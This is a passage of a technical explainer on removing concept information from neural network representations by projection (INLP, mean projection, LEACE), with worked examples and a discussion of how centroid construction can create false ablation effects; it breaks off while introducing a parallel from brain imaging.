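# Removing information from neural representations by projection: what such an ablation shows, and how to avoid false effects

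## What projection removal is and what it is meant to show

Projection removal deletes information from the vectors that a neural network computes while processing an input. A researcher chooses a property, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, looks for a direction in the vector space that carries it, and subtracts from each vector its component along that direction. The researcher then measures what has changed. For example, the network may predict words less well, or the vectors for two sentences may be less similar than before. Researchers take such a change as evidence that the network represented the property at that point, or that it needed the property. Experiments that remove something and measure the effect are called ablations.

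The arithmetic of projection removal fits on one line and is undisputed. People disagree about what one can conclude from a drop in a score after the removal, and following that disagreement requires a few terms.

### Representations, directions and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. Even a small model such as Pythia-160M uses 768 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector after layer ten as the starting vector plus everything that layers one to ten have added. The vector for a word at a given layer is the word's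 representation at that layer. To represent a whole sentence, researchers have to combine its token vectors, for instance by averaging them.

The simplest way to compare two vectors is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, (2, 1)·(1, 2) = 2 + 2 = 4. The dot product is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. A direction is a line through the origin, which can be specified by a vector v of length one. The dot product x·v measures how far a vector x extends along that line.

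One coordinate of a representation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for directions instead. They work with the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction v, and x·v measures roughly how strongly the concept is present in the representation x. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. Projection removal depends on it, because subtracting a direction can delete a concept only if the concept lies along that direction.

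A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from representations. For example, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a part-of-speech probe that should output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun when given the vectors for "The cat meows for dinner". A linear probe for a yes-or-no property multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The weights form a vector, so they give a direction that a researcher can remove.

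Probes need labels. Another way to examine representations is to ask which of them lie close together. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, collected roughly 2,000 pairs of English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech and unrelated meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". They call the second sentence of a pair the syntax twin of the first. If the network's vectors reflect syntax, the originals and the twins should have similar neighbourhoods. Suppose that sentence 402 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 17 among the originals. Twin 402 should then lie near twin 17 among the twins, and its rank there (1 for the nearest, 900 for the nine-hundredth nearest) shows how far this holds. The calculation runs over all N sentences, then again with the two sets exchanged, and the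 similarity is

similarity = 1 − (sum of all the ranks) / N².

For two unrelated sets, the average rank is about N/2, so the 2N ranks add up to about N² and the similarity is about 0. If every point has the same nearest neighbour in both sets, every rank is 1 and the similarity is very nearly 1.

### The operation

For a vector x and a direction v of length one, projection removal replaces x by

x′ = x − (x·v)v.

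Let x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of x along v is x·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Multiplying v by 2 gives (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting that from x leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). Since x′·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, x′ has no component along v, and applying the projection again would leave it unchanged.

In two dimensions this squeezes the whole plane onto one line. In 768 dimensions it leaves 767, which sounds like a small loss, and in one sense it is the smallest available: no vector orthogonal to v lies closer to x than x′ does. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, make this point in defence of the operation. But the loss need not be small for a particular comparison. When two vectors x and y both lose the direction v, their dot product becomes

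x′·y′ = x·y − (x·v)(y·v).

With y = (1, 2), the dot product x·y is 4. Since y·v = 2.2, removal subtracts the 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 that came from the components along v, leaving −0.4. The two vectors, which had pointed in similar directions, now point in opposite ones. The formula applies to any v, whether it represents syntax, meaning or nothing identifiable.

Some authors start from a vector c that does not have length one and perform the same operation by scaling within the formula, x′ = x − (x·c / |c|²)c. Acevedo and colleagues use this version with a centroid as c, which is the average of the representations of sentences that share a property. They compute each sentence's centroid from other sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence, so the direction removed can differ between sentences.

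Projection removal began as a way to reduce bias. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked with word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They derived a gender direction from differences such as "she" minus "he" and removed it from words like "nurse" that ought to be neutral. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to find the directions and removed one after another, a method they called iterative nullspace projection. They too wanted to keep gender or race out of a classifier's decisions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead used the method to explain a network. They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to find out whether its predictions depended on them. This use requires a higher standard of removal, because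 any other information lost along with the property may be what produced the result. When the goal is only to remove gender from a set of word vectors, some such loss is acceptable as long as the vectors stay useful.

### Decodable, encoded, used

Researchers draw three easily confused conclusions from ablations. A property is linearly decodable if some linear probe predicts it better than chance. It is encoded if some method, linear or not, can recover it from the representation. It is used if the network's output depends on it.

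An experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows that vectors can still encode information that a linear classifier can no longer decode. Before removal, a linear classifier distinguished words with male associations from words with female associations with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network trained on the same cleaned vectors still reached 85.0%. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance, so a test using only that classifier would have wrongly suggested that the gender information was gone.

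One successful probe can show that a network encodes a property, but the property may still be present however many probes fail to find it. However, Davies and Khakzar report the worry that an expressive probe, given enough training data, can memorise the answers to an arbitrary task, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe rather than the network. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they miss whatever the network stores in a nonlinear form.

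Barez and colleagues note that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the representation contains a yes-or-no property y twice, h = (y, y). If the later layers depend only on the first coordinate, the second encodes y just as well but has no effect, and a probe cannot distinguish it from the first.

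Harding (2023) treats information and use as separate criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosophical analysis of what it means for a network to represent something. The information criterion requires only a successful probe. The use criterion requires an intervention that makes the network do worse at its task. This intervention must reduce the information about the property available to every probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, while leaving information about all other properties roughly unchanged. Harding grants that real experiments will only approximate this.

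The conclusions an ablation can support depend on what the researcher measures afterwards. A linear probe's accuracy is evidence about whether information can be decoded, and similarity between representations is evidence, at most, about how it is encoded. Only a change in the network's own output is evidence about whether the network uses it. Acevedo and colleagues measured similarities and probe performance but did not intervene while the model was generating text, so their results concern how the model encodes syntax and meaning, not how it uses them.

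### The inference and its premises

In a typical argument from projection removal, a researcher removes a direction associated with some property at some layer and finds that similarity or accuracy falls. The researcher concludes that the representation encoded the property there and that the removal took away only that property. When the score is the network's accuracy at a task, the researcher often also concludes that the network used the property. Jiang observes that researchers also argue in reverse, taking little or no fall in the score as evidence that the network did not need the property, and that both arguments assume the removal succeeded. That assumption is one of six premises the inference needs.

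1. The direction captures the property. If it follows something that merely tends to accompany syntax, such as the choice of common words, then the fall concerns word choice.

2. The compared items played no part in building the direction. An average that includes a sentence's neighbours points partly towards those neighbours, and removing it lowers the sentence's similarity to them whether or not they share any property of interest. Acevedo and colleagues built their centroids from sentences outside the set of originals for this reason.

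3. The operation adds no effect of its own. Subtracting a whole centroid from a vector, and not just the vector's component along it, can leave a new component pointing the other way. Acevedo and colleagues found a case in which plain subtraction introduced spurious signals.

4. None of the property remains. In Jiang's example, removing the first coordinate turns (y, y) into (0, y). The original probe fails, and a new one recovers y perfectly from the second coordinate. This does little harm to the claim that the representation encoded y. It is fatal to the claim that the network has had to manage without it.

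5. Nothing else went with it. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where the verb must agree with "man". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT stops preferring "waves" to "wave". But suppose the removal also scrambled the information about how the sentence fits together. The failure is then no evidence that BERT used the number of the nouns.

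6. The fall exceeds the fall from a random removal of equal size. Elazar and colleagues point out that any modification of a representation may lower performance, whatever information it takes away. Removing as many randomly chosen directions shows how much of the damage comes from removal as such.

Depending on which premise fails, the ablation can overstate or understate the effect. Building the direction from the compared items exaggerates it, and so does collateral damage. Surviving copies of the property can hide an effect entirely, so a researcher who finds no change has as much checking to do as one who finds a large change. The following sections cover the premises in the order listed.

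## Choosing the direction to remove

A researcher who wants to remove a property usually starts with labeled representations, with labels such as "noun" or "verb", and must use them to choose a direction. Training a linear probe on the labels and removing its weight vector often fails, because the direction that best predicts a property is generally not the direction whose removal makes the property unpredictable.

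Let z be the property, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let n be noise, independent of z, with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The representation is

x = (z + n, n).

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same situation in brain recordings. One sensor picks up both a signal and the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat.

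### A probe's weight vector

The best probe has the weights (1, −1), since (z + n) − n = z, and it predicts the property with 100% accuracy. The two weights are equally large, although the second coordinate contains only the noise n. That coordinate helps only by cancelling the noise in the first.

To remove this direction, scale it to length one, v = (1, −1)/√2. The component of x along v is z/√2, and subtracting it gives

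x′ = (z + n, n) − (z/2, −z/2) = (n + z/2, n + z/2).

The removal has put half of z into a coordinate that had none before. Both coordinates are now proportional to z + 2n, and a new probe can guess z from their sign. When z = 1, the guess is right if n is greater than −1/2, which happens about 69% of the time, and the case z = −1 is symmetrical. The old probe now outputs 0 for every input, so anyone who checks only that probe will conclude that z is gone.

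Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. A filter has to suppress noise as well as pick up the signal, and suppressing noise turns it away from the pattern. In one of their examples, two classes differ only in the first coordinate, but the noise in the two coordinates is correlated, so the optimal classifier gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Removing a probe's weight vector from a network carries the same risk. The filter and the pattern are guaranteed to have the same direction if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but a trained network is unlikely to meet those conditions.

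In real networks, removing the direction that one classifier uses can barely reduce the accuracy of a new one. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and it reached 99.32% accuracy. After they removed the direction of its weight vector from the representations, a new classifier reached 98.98%. The forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports a similar result for contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction separating true from false statements without using labels. Removing that direction lowered the accuracy of new probes from 92% to 91%.

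Noise cancellation is one reason for this. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) describe another in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It concerns support vector machines, which researchers often use as probes. A support vector machine finds the widest gap between two classes. If the classes are fully separable, only the points at the edge of the gap determine its weights. Removing the weight vector closes the gap, so at least one point must end up on the wrong side, but most of the points may remain easy to separate.

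### Repeating the probe

If one removal leaves the property decodable, a researcher can train another probe and remove that one too. This is the iterative nullspace projection (INLP) of Ravfogel and colleagues:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project its weight vector out of every representation. With more than two classes there is a weight vector for each class, and all of them go.
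3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

Each new classifier is trained only on what the earlier removals left, so its weights are orthogonal to those of all the earlier classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this, and it means the whole sequence is equivalent to a single projection that removes all the directions at once.

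In the example, the second round starts from (n + z/2, n + z/2). All the points now lie on one line, so the probe can only find the direction (1, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0). INLP has succeeded in making z impossible to predict, but it has also deleted n, which was unrelated to z.

With hundreds of coordinates, the loss is less complete but can still be large. Haghighatkhah and colleagues report that INLP needs 10 to 15 projections to remove gender from a set of word vectors. Properties with many classes need far more. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) describes running 20 rounds of INLP on BERT to remove 18 part-of-speech tags. This deleted 360 dimensions, yet a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) applies 779 projections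 to remove a syntactic property with 41 classes.

Ravfogel and colleagues originally attributed the large numbers to the representations themselves, writing that gender spans dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough. Their method, R-LACE, alternates between training a classifier to predict the property and adjusting a projection to make that prediction worse, so it searches directly for the direction whose removal hurts prediction most. On the BERT biographies, removing one direction this way lowered gender accuracy to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% from always guessing the more common gender. INLP reached 53.21% after removing 100 directions. A classifier that predicted the person's profession from the same representations scored 79.14% before any removal, 78.86% after R-LACE and 71.94% after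 INLP.

Many orthogonal probes can each predict a property even when removing one direction is enough to defeat them all. The discussion under *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gives a simple example. Suppose that every positive item sits at (1, 1, …, 1) and every negative item at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect probe, and these probes are orthogonal. But the two groups differ along only one line, and projecting out (1, 1, …, 1) sends every point to the origin. If the first classifier used this direction, INLP would finish in one round. If each classifier used a single coordinate instead, INLP would remove the coordinates one at a time, and those remaining would still predict the property. So a long run of successful probes is weak evidence that a network stores a property in many places.

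The extra directions also affect other measurements. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared INLP with a method that removes fewer directions, testing how well the similarities between word vectors match human judgements. INLP scored higher, with a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373. Adding random projections to the other method produced the same improvement, so INLP's advantage came from removing many directions rather than from removing gender.

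INLP does find the right directions for some objectives. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues prove that it is optimal when each round picks the unit-length direction whose component has the largest covariance with the property, meaning that the two rise and fall together the most. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), because the noise is uncorrelated with z and so using the second coordinate doesn't increase the covariance.

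### The difference between class means

The direction (1, 0) is easy to find without training anything. Average the representations with z = 1, which gives (1, 0), average those with z = −1, which gives (−1, 0), and subtract. The difference is (2, 0). Projecting it out of x leaves (0, n), from which no probe of any kind can recover z, and the noise survives in the second coordinate. Haghighatkhah and colleagues call this mean projection, and it is the economical method they compared with INLP. For k classes it requires k − 1 directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues use one per class, the mean of that class minus the mean of everything else. (The sentence centroids of Acevedo and colleagues are also averages, but they remove the average itself, not a difference between two.)

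Several other calculations also give the difference in means. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues looked for the single direction whose deletion most damages a linear regression that predicts z. That direction is the covariance of x with z, which points along the difference in means when z has two values. The regression's own weights, which INLP would remove, generally point in a different direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), a paper on directions that represent concepts, reverses the regression and predicts each coordinate of x from the label. With two classes this also gives the difference in means, which is more robust to noise than a classifier's weights.

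A related split appears in steering, where researchers add a direction to a network's representations to change its behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports earlier comparisons showing that the difference in means can steer a model better than a trained probe, and that the two can detect a concept equally well but have different effects as interventions.

### When the class means coincide

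After mean projection, the two classes have the same mean. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean. This holds for any number of classes and any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy. The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with every label.

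One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function over a set of points is at least the function's value at their average). A linear predictor's average loss on a class is therefore at least its loss at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so it can do no better than a constant guess. The other half covers the case where one class has a different mean from the rest. Starting from the best constant guess, giving the predictor a small weight along the difference in means lowers the cross-entropy, so no constant guess is optimal.

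The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, ten positive items might lie on a line, nine at 1 and one at −9, with ten negative items at 0. Both classes have mean 0, so logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, can do no better than a constant guess. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 items correctly, so a researcher who trained only the usual logistic regression probe would miss class information that a linear classifier can use.

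Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its class, and that removing the difference in means then leaves most points easy to separate. They measure success by the number of misclassifications, so they can describe mean projection as failing in cases where it always succeeds by the definition of Belrose and colleagues.

As a remedy, Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median. A point's depth is the smallest number of data points that any flat boundary through it can leave on one side, and a Tukey median is a point of greatest depth. Removing the difference between the two medians guarantees at least as many misclassifications as the smaller of the two depths. They also prove that, in the worst case, no single projection can do much better. But the guaranteed depth for N points in d dimensions is only about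 N/(d + 1), so with 7,500 points per class in 300 dimensions, the method guarantees only about 25 errors among 15,000 points. Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in high dimensions, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend ordinary means in practice. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest excluding outliers before averaging.

Making the class means equal does not remove other differences between the classes. If one class is tightly clustered and another is widely spread around the same centre, a nonlinear probe can still distinguish them. *MANCE* (2026) partly addresses this by adding a step that removes directions in which the spread of the two classes differs most.

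### LEACE

Mean projection makes z unrecoverable in the example, but it changes the data more than necessary. It replaces the first coordinate, z + n, with 0, although only z had to go. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the method Belrose and colleagues derived to avoid this. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all the representations. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they become uncorrelated and each has variance one, and W⁺ reverses this. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data correlate with the labels. From right to left, the formula has these steps:

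1. Subtract the mean from x.
2. Whiten the result.
3. Keep only the part that correlates with the labels.
4. Undo the whitening.
5. Subtract what comes out from the original x.

For a property with two values, the formula becomes simpler. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the representations, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of coordinates i and j. Let s be the covariance of x with z, which points along the difference in class means, and let w = Σ⁻¹s, the weights of the linear regression that predicts z. If Σ has an inverse, then

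r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·s)] s.

LEACE uses the probe w to determine how much to subtract from each representation, and the difference in means s to determine the direction along which to subtract it. In the example, s = (1, 0), w = (1, −1), w·s = 1 and μ = 0, so the probe returns z, LEACE subtracts (z, 0), and (n, n) remains.

The table compares the results. The last column is the average squared distance between x and what replaces it.

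| Removal | What remains of (z + n, n) | Accuracy of the best new linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's weights, once | (n + z/2, n + z/2) | 69% | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 50% | 1 |

Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to x of any transformation that multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant, and leaves no covariance between the result and the labels. This holds for ordinary distance and for any distance that gives some directions more weight than others, so a researcher need not know which directions matter most to the network.

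The result is compatible with the fact that an orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point orthogonal to v, because a representation can be free of z without being orthogonal to (1, 0). The vector (n, n) has a component of n along (1, 0) that contains no information about z, but an orthogonal projection deletes it anyway. LEACE, an oblique projection, moves the data along the same direction as mean projection but onto a different line.

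Choosing the method that changes the representations less matters in large models. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an orthogonal method that is equivalent to mean projection when there are two classes. Both methods remove everything a linear probe could use, so Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage SAL does to other features. Using SAL alone would have led to an overestimate of how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

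LEACE has drawbacks too. An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as when x = (0, 1) becomes (1, 1) in the example. At some layers of some models, Belrose and colleagues found that the representations grew until the network's output was no longer a valid number. They solved this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection, since any blend of the two still removes the covariance. LEACE also requires an estimate of the whole covariance matrix, which has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 coordinates, whereas a class mean has 768. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE on about four million tokens. With a small sample, the erasure is still exact on the data used for fitting but may be poor on new data.

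The smallest change is not always the best one. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) points out that many transformations meet the requirement of zero covariance. Its method, SPLINCE, chooses one that also preserves the covariance between the representation and a task the researcher cares about. This suits someone who wants a useful classifier without gender information. It needs more care in an ablation, because the researcher is trying to find out what the task depends on, and SPLINCE would preserve part of that information.

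### Correcting a probe with the covariance matrix

Sometimes a researcher has a probe but no labels, for instance because the probe comes from an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search. There is then no difference in class means to compute. A commenter on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gives a rule for this case: for a probe with weights v, remove the direction Σv instead of v. In the example, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so for v = (1, −1)

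Σv = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0),

which is the difference in means. Haufe and colleagues had derived the same formula as a way to turn a filter into a pattern that researchers can interpret.

The rule works because any linear probe trained after the removal computes w·x for some w orthogonal to Σv. The covariance between w·x and the old probe's output v·x is w·Σv, which is zero, so the new probe's output is uncorrelated with the old one's. If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, uncorrelated linear functions of the data are also independent. In that case the removal deletes all information about v·x, and a nonlinear probe cannot recover it either.

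The guarantee applies to the probe's output, which matches the property only if the probe is very good. Suppose a poor probe trained on the example has v = (1, 0). Its output is z + n, which has the right sign 84% of the time. The rule gives Σv = (2, 1), and projecting that out leaves a multiple of z − n. This is uncorrelated with z + n, as guaranteed, but it also has the right sign 84% of the time, so the property can still be predicted as accurately as the probe predicted it before the removal.

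For a probe fitted by linear regression on labelled data, v = Σ⁻¹s, so Σv = s and the rule reproduces mean projection. When labels are available, computing the means directly is simpler. For unlabelled data, one of the developers of contrast-consistent search suggested in the same discussion sorting the items by the probe's own predictions and taking the difference in means between the two groups. The developer also thought that even supervised probes were probably the wrong choice for ablations.

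### What the labels bring with them

For an ordinary two-class property, it is sensible to start with the difference in class means. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested INLP, mean projection and LEACE on BERT. They recommend starting with mean projection, because it takes little compute, and adding LEACE if the control tests reveal a problem. The case for LEACE is stronger when the removal covers many classes or layers, because unnecessary changes accumulate.

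None of these methods can separate the property from anything correlated with it in the sample. If the nouns in a sample are on average more common words than the verbs, the difference in means points partly towards word frequency. LEACE keeps the change small, but it collapses the data along the same mixed direction. A better formula cannot fix this, so the researcher has to balance the sample, for instance by matching nouns and verbs for frequency before averaging.

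A sample that is balanced overall may also be imbalanced within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues note that even when gender can't be linearly decoded across a whole set of biographies, it can still be decodable among the nurses alone. In some of their experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession. With class means, one can similarly compute the difference within each subgroup and remove all the resulting directions, though this removes more of the representation.

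## Keeping the compared sentences out of the removed direction

A direction can follow the intended property closely and still give a false result if the researcher built it from the sentences being compared. Suppose a researcher removes from sentence A the average of a group that includes its neighbour B. That average contains part of B's representation, so removing it makes A and B less similar even if the sentences in the group have nothing in common. This fault has no standard name, but "neighbour contamination" describes it.

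Acevedo and colleagues designed their experiments on syntax and meaning to keep the compared sentences out of the removed direction. The design depends on which sentences they compared and which they averaged.

### The sentences

The syntax experiment needed groups of sentences with the same structure and unrelated meanings. Acevedo and colleagues asked Google's language model Gemini for a list of part-of-speech sequences, which they call templates, and then for up to 100 English sentences per template. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the template determiner, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, determiner, noun. They discarded templates that produced unnatural sentences or had fewer than five sentences. This left 2,098 sentences of at most ten words in 96 templates, an average of about 22 per template.

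Gemini and ChatGPT then wrote a syntax twin for each of these originals, using a different meaning and vocabulary as instructed. The twin of the sentence about the traveler is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The average word overlap between twins and originals was only 0.1, and no sentence belongs to both sets.

Two sentences can have the same template, and so the same parts of speech, but different syntax. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the phrase "with a spoon" describes the eating, but in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist. Acevedo and colleagues looked at examples from every template and found that sentences with the same template usually had the same structure.

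For the experiment on meaning, Acevedo and colleagues paired each original sentence with an English paraphrase that had a different structure. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They also used translations of each original into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and a native or advanced speaker checked at least 50 translations in each language. After they dropped paraphrases that shared too many words with their originals, about 2,000 pairs remained.

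Most of the results come from DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and two smaller models gave similar ones. Acevedo and colleagues got one vector per sentence by either averaging the vectors of its last few tokens or joining them end to end. Joining preserves word order, which matters more for syntax.

### Ranking the neighbours

The similarity formula given earlier uses only ranks within one set, so it doesn't use the distance between an original and its own twin. As a check, Acevedo and colleagues shuffled one set so that each original was matched with an unrelated twin, and the similarity was about 0 at every layer.

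Every vector was scaled to length one before distances were measured. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so a sentence's nearest neighbour is the one with the highest cosine. The score depends only on the order of the cosines. If hundreds of sentences are almost equally close to a given sentence, a small change in one cosine can move a neighbour hundreds of places down the list. A small contamination could therefore have a large effect on the score.

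### What goes into a centroid

For each original, Acevedo and colleagues average the twins that share its template and remove the original's component along this syntactic centroid. For the twins, they use centroids built from originals. No centroid therefore includes a sentence from the set whose neighbourhoods it alters.

The stated purpose of the rule is to avoid "spuriously strong ablation effects", in which the operation "removes components of the neighbors". The risk is greatest for the sentences that matter most, because if the network represents syntax, a sentence's nearest neighbours will often share its template. An average over that template within the same set would then consist of those neighbours.

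The centroid for an original includes its own twin. This is harmless here because the formula never compares the two directly, but it would be a flaw in an experiment that measured the cosine between a sentence and its twin.

Exchanging the sets also means that originals and twins don't lose their components along the same centroids. If they did, any accidental feature of those centroids would leave a trace in both sets and could make their neighbourhoods look alike. The experiment on meaning lacks this protection. Its semantic centroid is the average of the six translations, which excludes the original and the paraphrase, but both lose their component along it. This probably biases their remaining similarity upwards, which would make the removal look weaker.

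Acevedo and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with contaminated centroids, so the size of the error they avoided is unknown for their data. We can still work out the error's direction and rough size in a simple model.

### A toy calculation

The following calculation doesn't come from the literature. Suppose that all vectors have length one, that every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and that we sort the vectors arbitrarily into groups of five. The grouping carries no information, so a sound method should leave each vector as similar to the others in its group as to those outside it.

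Such vectors can be written as

x_i = (g + e_i)/√2,

where g is a part that all the vectors have in common and e_i is peculiar to item i. Let g and all the e_i have length one and be orthogonal to each other. Two different vectors then share only g, and their dot product is 1/2. Call e_i the noise of item i.

**The centroid contains the whole group.** For a group of five, the dot product of each x_i with the centroid c is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6, and the squared length of c is also 0.6. The removal therefore subtracts c exactly once. The common part g disappears, and what remains of x_i is its own noise with weight 0.8 and the noise of each of the four other members with weight −0.2, all divided by √2. For two members of the group,

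dot product = [2 × 0.8 × (−0.2) + 3 × 0.2²]/2 = −0.1
squared length = [0.8² + 4 × 0.2²]/2 = 0.4
cosine = −0.1/0.4 = −0.25.

Vectors from different groups no longer have anything in common, so their cosine is 0.

The value −0.25 does not depend on the starting cosine of 0.5. The members of a group of n add up to n times the centroid, and this sum lies entirely along the removed direction. After the removal, the members must add up to zero. If they all have the same length L and the same cosine with each other, then

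0 = nL² + n(n − 1)L² × cosine,

and the cosine is −1/(n − 1). No set of n vectors can have a lower average cosine, because the squared length of a sum can't be negative. A random group of five and a group with a strong common property would both end up at −0.25. The number says nothing about whether there was a property to remove.

If the lengths differ, the members still add up to zero, and their average dot product is still negative.

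**Each item leaves only itself out.** An obvious repair is to average the other four members and to do this separately for each item. The squared length of this centroid is (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625, so the removal subtracts 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 of it. What remains of x_i is 0.2g, its own noise with weight 1, and the noise of each other member with weight −0.2, all divided by √2. Then

dot product = [0.2² − 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2²]/2 = −0.12
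squared length = [0.2² + 1 + 4 × 0.2²]/2 = 0.6
cosine = −0.12/0.6 = −0.20.

Leaving an item out of its own centroid barely helps, because it only stops the item from losing a part of itself. Item j is still part of what item i loses, and vice versa. The noise of each fellow member still has a weight of −0.2.

**The centroid is disjoint.** Now build each group's centroid from five outside items that take no part in the comparison. Its squared length is again 0.6, but its dot product with x_i is only 0.5, so the removal subtracts 5/6 of it. What remains of x_i is g/6, its own noise with weight 1, and the noise of each of the five outsiders with weight −1/6, all divided by √2. Two members of the group share g/6 and the noise of the outsiders:

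dot product = [1/36 + 5/36]/2 = 1/12
squared length = [1/36 + 1 + 5/36]/2 = 7/12
cosine = 1/7, or about 0.14.

Members of different groups share only g/6, so their cosine is 1/42, or about 0.02. This time, members of the same group look more alike than members of different groups. An average over five items still contains a good deal of each item's noise, and subtracting that average from every member gives them all the same unwanted feature.

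The table gives the results for groups of five, the general formula for groups of n (with n outsiders for the disjoint centroid), and the values for groups of 22, the average size in Acevedo and colleagues' data.

| Centroid built from | Cosine between groups, n = 5 | Cosine within a group, n = 5 | Within a group, any n | Within a group, n = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 0.00 | −0.25 | −1/(n − 1) | −0.05 |
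| All members except the item itself | 0.03 | −0.20 | −1/n | −0.05 |
| Outside items only | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1/(n + 2) | 0.04 |

All the errors shrink as the groups grow, because each member then makes up less of the average. A disjoint centroid is still safer, because its shared noise holds the members of a group together and understates the effect of the removal, while contamination drives them apart and exaggerates it.

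Because the similarity measure depends only on ranks, shared noise could matter more than a cosine of 0.14 suggests. The toy model shows this with two sets of 2,000 vectors that have the same arbitrary groups. Before the removal, all cosines are equal, so the ranks are random and the similarity is about 0. After removing disjoint centroids of five, every item's nearest neighbours in both sets are the four other members of its group, and the similarity exceeds 0.99. The effect on real sentences would be much smaller, because their cosines already differ widely. This error cannot explain why similarity fell when Acevedo and colleagues removed the syntactic centroids, but it might explain a little of the similarity that remained.

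### Negative correlations in brain scans

Brain researchers encountered and measured the same problem years earlier. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a series of values over time, related to blood oxygen, for each of thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. Researchers often choose one voxel or region as a seed and correlate its series with all the others to find out which parts of the brain fluctuate together. Each series is a vector, and the correlation between two series is the cosine between them after subtracting each one's mean.

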